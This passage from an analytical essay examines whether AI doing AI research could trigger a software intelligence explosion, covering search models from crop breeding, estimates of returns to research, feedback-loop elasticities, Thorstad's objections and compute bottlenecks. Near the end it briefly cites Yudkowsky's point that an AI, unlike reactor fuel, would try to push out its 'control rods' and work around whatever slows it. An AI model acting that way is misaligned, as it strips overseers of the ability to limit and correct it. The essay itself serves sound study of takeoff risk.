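where ln is the natural logarithm. The best of a thousand draws is about 7.5, and the best of a million is about 14.4, so a thousand times as much work less than doubles the result. After a thousand draws, one more adds about a thousandth of a unit on average. After a million, it adds a millionth.

At some point another trial costs more than it is likely to gain, and the breeders should stop. Evenson and Kislev call such a technology exhausted, but only in an economic sense, since better varieties still exist and cheaper trials would make the search worth resuming. By making trials cheaper, AI could restart progress in a field where people have given up. With this distribution, though, trials would have to become a thousand times cheaper to justify running a million of them instead of a thousand.

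### Thin tails and heavy tails

The result depends heavily on how rare very good ideas are, which is described by the tail of the distribution. A Pareto distribution has a heavier tail than an exponential one, and the chance that a draw from it exceeds x is 1/x^a. With a = 2, one draw in a hundred exceeds 10 and one in ten thousand exceeds 100. The best of N draws then grows roughly as N^(1/a), so expanding the search helps more when a is smaller.

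| Distribution of quality | Best of 1,000 draws | Best of 1,000,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| Pareto, a = 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| Pareto, a = 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, used a model of this kind to explain why productivity kept rising by a fairly steady percentage each year while the number of researchers grew enormously and the number of patents did not. American inventors received about 40,000 patents a year in 1915, 1950 and 1985.

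In his model, an idea earns a patent only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product. The chance that the Nth idea does so is 1/N, whatever the distribution, because each of the N ideas is equally likely to be the best. Researchers therefore need ever more ideas to produce the same number of patents. A constant number of patents can still raise productivity by a steady percentage if the average patent remains the same percentage improvement.

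In *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, an earlier version of the work, Kortum (1994) proved that only a Pareto distribution has this property. With a = 3, for example, a new record is on average 50% better than the old one, whether the old one was 2 or 200. With the exponential distribution, a new record is on average one unit better, which is a 50% improvement on 2 but only 0.5% on 200.

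A Pareto tail doesn't guarantee large returns. The statistical estimates that Kortum cites generally imply an exponent above 10. With an exponent that high, a thousandfold increase in accumulated research would at most double productivity. These estimates concern industry in general, and AI software may well differ.

### Combining ideas

Inventors also make new ideas out of old ones, so each discovery can increase the number of candidates. Suppose people start with 100 ideas, try every pair, and find that one pair in a hundred gives a useful new idea. The 4,950 pairs yield about 50 new ideas, which people can combine with each other and with the old ones. If they try all the new pairs in each round, at the same success rate, the total grows from 150 to about 210, 320, 620 and 2,000 over the next four rounds.

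Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) explain the Industrial Revolution with a model in which people make new goods by combining and modifying earlier ones. They argue that this process has operated for at least 200,000 years and was bound to produce a very long period of slow change followed by a sudden takeoff.

But someone has to try all those pairs. The last round in the example requires about 142,000 trials, against 4,950 in the first. If people could manage only 10,000 trials a round, they would find about 100 ideas a round, however many more pairs there were. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate new ideas than by our ability to process them into usable form. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains that societies in his model at first have the resources to investigate every possible combination,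 so growth accelerates. Later there are more combinations than they can investigate, and the pace of growth depends on research effort.

In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), the economist Charles Jones combines ingredients and random draws in one model. Researchers fill a cookbook with recipes, each of which can include or leave out any of n ingredients. That makes 2^n possible recipes, and the quality of each is a separate random draw. Most are poor. Jones gives the example of chicken ice cream, which is attributed to the economist George Akerlof.

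With so many recipes, even a thin tail gives steady gains. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, and with the exponential distribution the best has a quality of about 7.5. Twenty ingredients make about a million recipes with a best of 14.4, and thirty make about a billion with a best of 21.4. Each new ingredient adds about 0.69 to the best recipe's quality. If the number of ingredients grows by a constant percentage each year, so does the quality of the best recipe.

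Each new ingredient brings a steady gain, but the gain per test shrinks because each ingredient adds more recipes than the last. The twenty-first adds about a million recipes, and the thirty-first adds about a billion. By the same multiplication, early airplane builders had some thirteen million possible gliders to choose from. Jones asks whether researchers could evaluate so many combinations, and suggests that they can quickly discard most of the bad ones, much as chess grandmasters ignore most lines of play. He also quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote in 1910 that "sterile combinations do not even present themselves to the mind of the inventor".

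That may be true of experts, but they already know much of what a program would need to learn. A searcher that never thinks of chicken ice cream already has an excellent heuristic. A searcher without one has to test every combination it considers, and the number of possible combinations doesn't prevent diminishing returns.

Jones offers some evidence for thin tails. If new ideas are only slightly better than old ones, steady percentage growth requires more and more of them, so the number of patents should rise. The number of American patents has risen steeply since the 1980s, reaching 390,000 in 2019, about half of them of foreign origin. If ideas followed Kortum's Pareto distribution, an increase this large should have made the economy grow about eight times as fast, which didn't happen. Changes in the law may explain part of the increase. But Jones also cites a measure of breakthrough patents,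 which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. Their number rose unevenly over the twentieth century, but more than twentyfold in total.

### Letting the best design set the speed of search

In all the calculations so far, people supply the draws. Under recursive self-improvement, the program's discoveries would also speed up its search. As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose a program searches for better searchers, where a searcher's quality is the number of designs it can test in a day. The program always runs the best searcher it has found. We ignore luck, so after N draws the program's speed is the typical best of N.

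With the exponential distribution, a program that has made a thousand draws tests 7.5 designs a day. It takes about 75,000 days, or roughly 200 years, to reach a million draws and a speed of 14.4 designs a day. The next speed increase of the same size takes about 135,000 years. Each better searcher still speeds up the search, but the gains come more and more slowly.

With a Pareto distribution, the number of draws follows the equation

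dN/dt = N^(1/a)

where t is time. The outcome depends on whether a is above or below 1.

| Exponent a | How the speed of search grows |
|---|---|
| 10 | As the ninth root of time, so each doubling of speed takes 512 times as much total time |
| 3 | As the square root of time |
| 2 | In proportion to time |
| 1.5 | As the square of time |
| 1 | Exponentially, with a constant doubling time |
| 0.5 | Without limit in a finite time |

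For any a above 1, the speed grows as t^(1/(a − 1)). This growth can be rapid, but its percentage rate always falls. When a is 0.5, doubling the number of draws makes the search four times as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. These intervals add up to a finite time, as in the speed explosion that Chalmers described, though a real program would reach some other limit first. In terms of returns to research, r is 1/a here, so growth runs away when r is above 1.

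Combining components can also change the result. If the program could recognise bad combinations without testing them, and added new components at a rate proportional to the quality of its best design, growth would be exponential even with a thin tail. If it had to test each combination, the search would again take 135,000 years.

The answer also changes if each draw measures the logarithm of speed rather than speed. With the same exponential distribution, best draws of 7.5 and 14.4 would correspond to speeds of about 1,800 and 1.8 million designs a day. Raising e to the power of an exponentially distributed number gives a Pareto distribution, whose exponent is 1 divided by the mean of the exponential distribution. A mean of 1 therefore produces exponential growth, and a mean of 2 produces a runaway. If the logarithm instead follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a thousandfold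 larger search makes the best searcher only about five times as fast.

Jones finds the same sensitivity in his own model. When the number of combinations explodes, drawing productivity from a bell curve gives steady exponential growth, but drawing the logarithm of productivity from one makes the growth rate rise over time.

Logarithms may be the more natural measure for AI software, because many improvements are percentages. For example, AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and it would probably have cut a longer run by about 1% too. But we can't infer how rare large gains are from the fact that gains multiply. Exponents of 0.9 and 1.1 lead to very different futures, yet a record of past improvements would rarely be good enough to distinguish them, because the tail consists of discoveries that almost nobody has made yet.

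### Drawing from a better distribution

These calculations treat a better searcher as one that makes the same guesses faster. But a better inventor also makes better guesses, and this can matter more than the shape of the tail.

In 1929 the breeders in Barbados began a second programme, in which they chose parent plants for particular traits. Its first five successful varieties took about 1,800 seedlings each. Over the same decade, at the same station, the old programme of random crosses needed about 13,000 seedlings for each success. Choosing the parents made each seedling about seven times as likely to yield a successful variety.

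Suppose an AI system could keep improving its guesses in this way, so that however good it became, one draw in a hundred would make it 10% faster. If it starts with one draw a day, the first improvement takes about 100 days, the second 91 and the third 83. The endless series of intervals adds up to 1,100 days, so its speed would grow without limit in about three years. This doesn't require a heavy tail, because the distribution improves as fast as the searcher does.

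The sugarcane record gives some reason to doubt that the chance of success would stay constant. The next nine varieties from the new programme took about 2,700 seedlings each, 50% more than the first five. A better search method gave the breeders a richer set of candidates, but then they began to use that up too.

Evenson and Kislev used their model to work out what happens when basic research keeps improving every possible variety, say by 0.1 units a year. Breeders who make one trial a year will eventually improve their crops by 0.1 units a year on average. Breeders who make ten trials a year will have crops about 2.3 units better, but their crops will also improve by only 0.1 units a year. Extra testing raises crop quality once, and after that basic research sets the rate of improvement. By this reasoning, an AI system that ran vastly more experiments would not keep accelerating unless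 it also improved the ideas it was testing.

New breeding material had large effects during the Green Revolution, when high-yielding crops spread through developing countries. *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution* (Evenson and Kislev, 2005) calls this "recharge". International research centres employed less than 5% of the agricultural scientists in the international and national programmes combined, but 36% of the new varieties came from crosses made at these centres, and another 20% had a parent from one. Better material from a few scientists helped many others search more productively.

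However, Evenson and Kislev also show that inventors still have work to do after they find a better method. The economist Zvi Griliches had called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of invention", but breeders still had to use the method to develop varieties for each region. Farmers in Alabama got hybrid corn about 20 years after farmers in Iowa, and farmers in West Africa about 70 years after. A new method for designing AI could similarly need many separate tests before it helped with different kinds of model and task.

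### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Economists have also measured how much research it takes to sustain a given rate of progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If research productivity stayed constant, the same number of researchers could keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year, but it fell in nearly every case the paper examined.

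| Area | Yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|
| Density of computer chips | 6.8% |
| Crop yields from better seeds | about 5% |
| Survival from cancer and heart disease | about 5% |
| Individual US firms, on average | about 10% |
| US economy since the 1930s | 5.1% |

The number of components on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort across the US economy has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while productivity per researcher has fallen by a factor of 41. According to Relihan, writing for MIT's business school, the US has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

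This is roughly what diminishing returns to search would look like. It doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because chips kept improving by about 35% a year as research productivity fell, since the number of researchers grew. If AI systems did the research, each improvement could add to the research effort, and an explosion would depend on whether it added enough to make up for falling productivity. Bloom and colleagues also suggest that the productivity of chip research may have fallen so quickly because companies expanded the research so quickly. A sudden increase in AI researchers could use up the easier improvements in the same way.

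Some critics would not expect constant research effort to produce constant percentage gains, according to an OECD chapter on the debate. Suppose a team of plant breeders adds two bushels an acre to corn yields every year. That is a 4% gain when the yield is 50 bushels, but a 1.3% gain when it is 150. By the measure that Bloom and colleagues use, the team has become only a third as productive, although it still adds the same two bushels an acre each year.

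The measured output of each chip researcher depends heavily on whether we count percentage growth or components added. Density that doubles every two years grows about a millionfold in forty years, so even with 18 times as many researchers, each one now adds nearly 60,000 times as many components as before. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" That is still the right question for an intelligence explosion, which requires at least sustained percentage growth.

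The other dispute is about where the difficulty lies. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of US firms over 45 years. They found that firms were getting more patents per unit of research, and that the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth had stayed fairly steady. The growth that patents did not account for had declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

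A rise in patents per researcher does not by itself refute Bloom and his colleagues. In Jones's model, ideas become more numerous as each becomes a smaller improvement, so patents per researcher can rise while growth gets harder to sustain. But the 2025 draft of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* also found little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patenting, which is harder to explain this way. It seems that sustaining percentage growth has taken more and more research, and that economists still disagree about why.

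The reason affects how much a large number of AI researchers would achieve. As EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out, if each researcher is contributing less, the obvious remedy is to add more researchers. If firms instead have trouble turning ideas into growth, more ideas may not help the economy much. This second problem would be less of an obstacle to recursive self-improvement, because an AI company can use a better training method itself without finding a buyer for it.

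Technological progress has also sped up over most of history, even though the easiest discoveries came first. *Where I have landed on ideas getting harder to find* argues that people's skill at finding ideas and the effort they put into it have together usually grown faster than the difficulty of finding them. On this view, the slower growth of the past fifty years is the exception. The long record shows that greater skill and effort can more than offset diminishing returns for a very long time. But much of the added effort came from a growing number of people, and a software-only explosion would have to supply it on a fixed stock of hardware.

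## When improvement feeds on itself

Crop breeding and chip design needed more and more people to keep improving at the same pace. If AI systems did AI research, the improvements would supply the extra researchers, because better software would let the same computers run more of them, or more capable ones. Premise 4 is true if this supply grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement. It can be true even if each improvement takes more work than the last, because, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out, progress can still accelerate in calendar time.

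### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Chalmers states the premise in terms of intelligence. His proportionality thesis is that a system more intelligent by some amount can design systems more intelligent by the same amount. But intelligence has no agreed unit. Suppose four successive systems score 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on some scale, each ten times its designer's score. On a logarithmic scale they score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each gain is a smaller percentage than the one before. Chalmers accepts that for any scale on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another on which it fails.

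Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks instead how much an AI would gain by using its improvements to make further improvements. He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. Such a reaction levels off if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Fermi's team pulled out a control rod until k reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons then doubled every two minutes.

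Yudkowsky describes arguments for putting the equivalent number for AI below 1, about 1 or far above it. On many tasks, performance rises only with the logarithm of computing power. An AI that put 1,000 units of work into improving itself might then get back log(1,000), or about 6.91 units. Reinvesting those would give it log(1,006.91), which is still about 6.91, so the process would stop almost at once. But the world economy is full of intelligent people who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially, which suggests a number slightly above 1. Yudkowsky expects a much higher number for AI, because an AI could use its discoveries to enlarge or redesign its own brain, which people have never been able to do.

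None of these arguments measures the number. Economists have tried to estimate something similar without measuring intelligence, by asking how much research it takes to improve software.

### The condition for acceleration

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example. An AI system that can do all of AI research writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough improvements to double its efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two copies. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. Two copies then need 3 months to write the next 6 papers, and four copies need 4.5 months to write the 18 after that. Progress slows even though the number of copies keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the first three doublings take 2,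 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up.

More generally, let S be the efficiency of the software and E the research effort. A standard model of research, leaving out a constant, is

dS/dt = E^m × S^(1 − b)

where m describes how well researchers work in parallel. If m is 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done. If m is 0.6, they get only about 1.5 times as much done, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The other number, b, describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. With a constant research effort, b = 0 gives steady percentage growth, and b = 1 gives the same absolute gain every year, like the breeders who added two bushels an acre.

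On fixed hardware, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. If AI does all the research, E is therefore proportional to S, and the equation becomes

dS/dt = S^(1 + m − b)

Dividing by S gives the percentage growth rate, S^(m − b). This rises as the software improves only if m is greater than b, that is, if r = m/b is greater than 1. This r is also the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The two are equal because efficiency grows m/b times as fast as effort when effort grows at a steady rate.

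Each doubling takes 2^(b − m) times as long as the one before. If b = 0.5 and m = 0.6, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. If m is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before. The table shows how long the software takes to reach various levels if the first doubling takes 100 days.

| Efficiency compared with the start | m = 0.6, b = 0.5 | m = 0.4, b = 0.5 |
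|---|---|---|
| A thousand times | 2.0 years | 3.8 years |
| A million times | 3.1 years | 11.4 years |
| A billion times | 3.6 years | 26.5 years |
| Infinite | 4.1 years | Never |

It would be hard to tell early on which of these was happening, because the third doubling takes 87 days in one case and 115 in the other, and measurements of AI progress are too rough to detect that difference reliably. Improvements get harder to find even when growth accelerates. With m = 0.6, each doubling takes 87% more researcher time than the last, but twice as many researchers are working on it, so it takes fewer days.

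Growth that slows down can still be very fast. Eth and Davidson work out a case with r = 0.7 in which researchers lose nothing by working in parallel. Each doubling of the software's efficiency takes 35% longer than the last, but if the first takes a month, the software still becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year.

### Why the infinity is not a forecast

With m = 0.6, the intervals between doublings add up to about four years, after which the formula gives infinite efficiency. This result depends on assuming that m and b stay the same however good the software becomes, which cannot be true. Thorstad recounts that in 1960 researchers fitted a curve of this type to the world's population, and that it reached infinity in 2026. The world now has a little over eight billion people, and population growth has been slowing for decades.

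A computer can do only so many operations a second, so there must be a limit to the useful work software can get out of it. At that limit, more research achieves nothing and r is 0. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume that software could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient after AI takes over AI research. With m = 0.6 and a first doubling of 100 days, a doubling would still take about 25 days at the lower limit and 2.5 days at the higher. The formula also leaves out the time it takes to train each new model, which would matter long before doublings took hours.

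So the useful result is that if r is above 1, growth keeps accelerating until something the formula leaves out brings r down.

### Estimates from past software

AI has not taken over AI research, but r can be estimated from the decades people have spent improving software. The estimate is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For computer algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson use a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year on large problems. American programming employment and the number of computer science degrees both grew by about 7% a year, so r is about 4. Eth and Davidson advise particular caution with this estimate.

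Most of their other figures come from Epoch AI, which did a fuller statistical analysis using the number of researchers in each field.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, used for planning problems | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 |

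Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to modern AI, but its estimate ranges widely, from 0.8 to 2.4. They think r could be up to twice as high counting improvements made after the main training, such as giving a model better tools, and perhaps twice as high again counting new abilities as well as efficiency. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. But past researchers had more computing power every year, and a software-only explosion would not have that growth, so they reduce the guess to between 0.5 and 2.

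In proportional terms, 1 is exactly in the middle of that range. The estimates therefore show that acceleration is possible but give almost no evidence of whether it is likely. The adjustments are also judgements, not measurements, and they are large enough to determine the answer. Even the original data fit the question imperfectly, because the figure for image recognition measures how efficiently people could train the software, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run them.

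Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, also found suggestive but very uncertain evidence that r is above 1. They argued that targeted experiments would be the best way to learn more. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of acceleration at 60%, but their paper draws heavily on the same estimates as Eth and Davidson's, so it is hardly independent support.

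### Loops and their weakest links

The formula assumes that doubling software's efficiency doubles the research it does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a chain of separate links. It measures each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%.

In their basic model, the efficiency of today's software affects the discovery of further improvements in two ways. The direct effect is that past discoveries make later ones harder or easier to find. The second effect is a loop through AI itself, as more efficient software leads to more capable AI, which finds more improvements. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Acceleration sustains itself if the direct effect and the strength of the loop add up to more than 1.

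Suppose the direct effect is 0.5, a 1% rise in efficiency makes AI 0.8% more capable, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up discovery by 0.5%. The loop then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Adding the direct effect gives a total of 0.9, so growth slows down. If a 1% rise in capability sped up discovery by 0.7% instead, the loop would have a strength of 0.56, the total would be 1.06, and growth would accelerate. In the earlier formula, the direct effect is 1 − b and the loop has a strength of m, so the total exceeds 1 exactly when m is greater than b.

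In this model, an intelligence explosion might not follow once machines can design better machines, though Good wrote that it "unquestionably" would. A company could hand over all its AI research to AI and still see progress slow down, because automating the research does not guarantee that the total exceeds 1.

The links can also weaken as the software improves. Speeding up one part of training, such as the routine that AlphaEvolve improved, helps less and less once the other parts use most of the compute. A part can also reach its own limit. A routine that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. They expect AI to help most where results take little compute to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less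 in finding new designs for models.

More capable AI also earns revenue that can pay for chips and data, which creates further loops. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. This route to an intelligence explosion doesn't need premise 5, because it relies on more hardware as well as better software.

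### Is the loop sustaining itself yet?

Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough calculation of how strong the loop is now. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The efficiency of training has roughly tripled each year, and so have the inputs to AI research. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives a return to research, r, of about 1.
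2. One point on the index corresponds to a gain in efficiency of about 15%.
3. If r is 1, a 15% gain in efficiency takes about 15% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if an extra point of capability makes AI research at least 15% more productive.
4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have reported that using Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point.

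Since 9% is less than 15%, they conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating by itself. The engineers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive to reach the threshold over those 16 points. The real effect is probably below 9%, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and engineers' work is only part of research.

But this is an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful for research. For example, if the effect of a point had risen evenly from nothing, the latest point would have been worth about 17%, above the threshold. If the engineers had really become only twice as productive, the latest point would have been worth about 9%, well below it. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect has been growing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

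The result also depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving. The paper lists several estimates of this rate besides the one it uses. The table applies the paper's formula to each, keeping the assumption that research inputs triple every year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 | 42% |
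| Main training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| Main training, the figure they use | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| Whole development process, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| Whole development process, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The observed 9% falls short in every row except the last. Anson Ho of Epoch AI made the tenfold estimate in February 2026. If it is right and nothing else changes, the loop is already strong enough. But research inputs may also have grown more than threefold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months. If inputs grew faster for the same progress, r would be lower and the threshold higher.

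The low figures for small models are a reason for caution too. If most efficiency improvements appear only when companies train larger models, progress on fixed hardware could be much slower than past progress. There is also some evidence that AI agents run out of ideas sooner than people do. In one test on the nanoGPT contest, agents found improvements cheaply at first but levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while people kept making progress as they spent more.

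Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who helped write the paper, said in a note for METR (2026) that the calculation is "very loose" and meant as a first draft. They said the most uncertain part is how much a gain in capability speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Premise 4 also depends mainly on this effect. AI companies could measure it much better than outsiders can, for example by giving some of their researchers a new model before others and comparing how much the two groups get done.

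### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad thinks that advocates of an intelligence explosion have the burden of proving that growth would stay extremely fast while intelligence rose by several orders of magnitude, and that fast growth at one moment is very weak evidence of this.

His main target is one of Chalmers's arguments for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers points out that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems, since many people of Turing's time may have been more intelligent than he was but did not design computers. Both replies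 seem right, and Chalmers's example gives very little support to a thesis about many successive generations of AI.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find, and cites the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research. But this example supports him less than it appears to, because research effort doubled just over four times between 1971 and 2014, while chip density doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore brought about five doublings of density (r was about 5). If denser chips had themselves supplied researchers in proportion to their density, progress would have accelerated enormously.

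Thorstad could answer that r may not stay high, and that progress in chips is now slowing as transistors approach the size of atoms. This is a serious reply, but software would not need to improve for ever to have enormous effects, since 21 doublings is a gain of about two million times.

A single bottleneck could also limit overall progress. If nine-tenths of a process became infinitely fast and the other tenth did not speed up at all, the whole would be only ten times as fast. Yudkowsky notes that the uranium in a nuclear reactor, unlike an AI, does not try to push out the control rods. An intelligent system would look for a way around whatever was slowing it down. That helps if a better algorithm can remove the bottleneck. It helps much less if the research has to wait for computing power, which better software can use more efficiently but cannot create.

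Thorstad also objects that ability grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains. But this finding, like Chalmers's thesis, depends on the scale used to measure ability. Chess ratings are logarithmic, since a player's expected odds against an opponent rise tenfold with every 400 points. The Epoch index likewise rises by a fixed number of points each time training becomes ten times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues account for this and still find that acceleration is possible if each point raises research productivity by a large enough percentage.

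Together, Thorstad's objections are a good reason not to be confident that an explosion will happen, but a weaker reason to think it very unlikely. He treats accelerating growth as an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, but in an ordinary model of research, growth accelerates if AI does the work and r is above 1. The available estimates of r are too uncertain to put the burden of proof mainly on one side. A thousandfold gain doesn't require acceleration, since the case with m = 0.4 reaches it in under four years.

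### From efficient software to superintelligence

Efficiency means doing the same task with less computing power. Software that is a thousand times as efficient could run a thousand times as many copies of the same AI, but as Hall argued, more speed does not give a system ideas it is incapable of having. A company could instead use the gain to train a more capable model. Making training ten times as efficient adds about 15 points on the Epoch index, nearly the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

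By that measure, the range Davidson and Houlden assume, from a million to 10^16 times, would allow 6 to 16 more steps of about that size. Nobody knows how many such steps separate an AI that can do all AI research from one that far exceeds the best people at nearly everything. The index might also rise less regularly outside the range Epoch measured.

Eth and Davidson give reasons to doubt that the limits are just above human ability. People differ widely in ability. AI systems will also probably use far more computation in training than a human brain uses while a person grows up, so there should be a lot of room for more efficient training. These are reasonable arguments against a limit close to the human level, but they don't show that software could reach the level Chalmers has in mind, which is as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

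Davidson and Houlden ran simulations with many combinations of their assumptions. They estimate about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress happening within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years of progress in the same time.

Acceleration could also be confined to a few kinds of ability. The loop needs only the abilities that help to find better algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. Broad capabilities, which matter for the rest of the economy, could lag far behind because they need different data. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. Progress could then be rapid in software and mathematics, where computers can check the results, and slow in work where success is harder to define.

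They also describe how a narrow acceleration might become a broad one. While trying to raise its benchmark scores, a system might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. Models with that algorithm could then acquire abilities nobody had built a benchmark for. This is possible, but a search that rewards only benchmark scores would not favor such an algorithm unless the benchmarks required it.

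The Epoch index might not show which kind of acceleration was under way, because it is made from benchmarks. Two models with nearly the same score on it performed very differently on Epoch's own work.

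## Compute, experiments and evaluation as limits on software alone

The condition that r is above 1 assumes that better software can supply whatever AI research needs. It can supply researchers, but researchers also need computing power for experiments, time to wait for results, a way to tell good results from bad, and facts about the world. Premise 5 depends on whether better software can make up for a fixed or slow supply of these.

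A bottleneck can rule out a runaway and still allow enormous growth. Suppose each doubling in Chalmers's speed explosion also required a one-week wait that nothing could shorten. Speed would never become infinite, because it could double at most once a week. But a year of weekly doublings would still multiply it by more than 10^15.

### More researchers, the same computers

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. A company with σ = 2 would use four times as much compute per researcher, and a company with σ = 0.5 would use 1.4 times as much.

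Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this into a standard formula for research effort:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is the compute for experiments, L is research labour from people or AI, and γ is the weight on compute. The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows and compute stays fixed, assuming both have equal weight and effort starts at 1.

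| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | None |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If σ is above 1, a software-only runaway requires r to be above 1, the same condition Forethought used. If σ is exactly 1, r times labour's weight must be above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, so a runaway requires improvements to get easier to find as the software gets better. A fixed team of people could then have started a runaway without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

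The middle case already requires a high r. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With that weight on labour, r would have to be above about 1.8. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, so only the very top of that range would be enough.

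Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought far more of it per employee. From this shift, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58. If that estimate is right, researchers can replace compute rather well.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading model. A company with ten times as much compute can run no more of these experiments if its leading model also takes ten times as much compute to train. The experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as they would if researchers could not work without them. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean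 that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

So the two versions give opposite answers, and the data are too weak to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption gives every company the same number of full-size experiments in every year, which is a serious problem for a study of what happens when that number changes. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for 2024, that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs.

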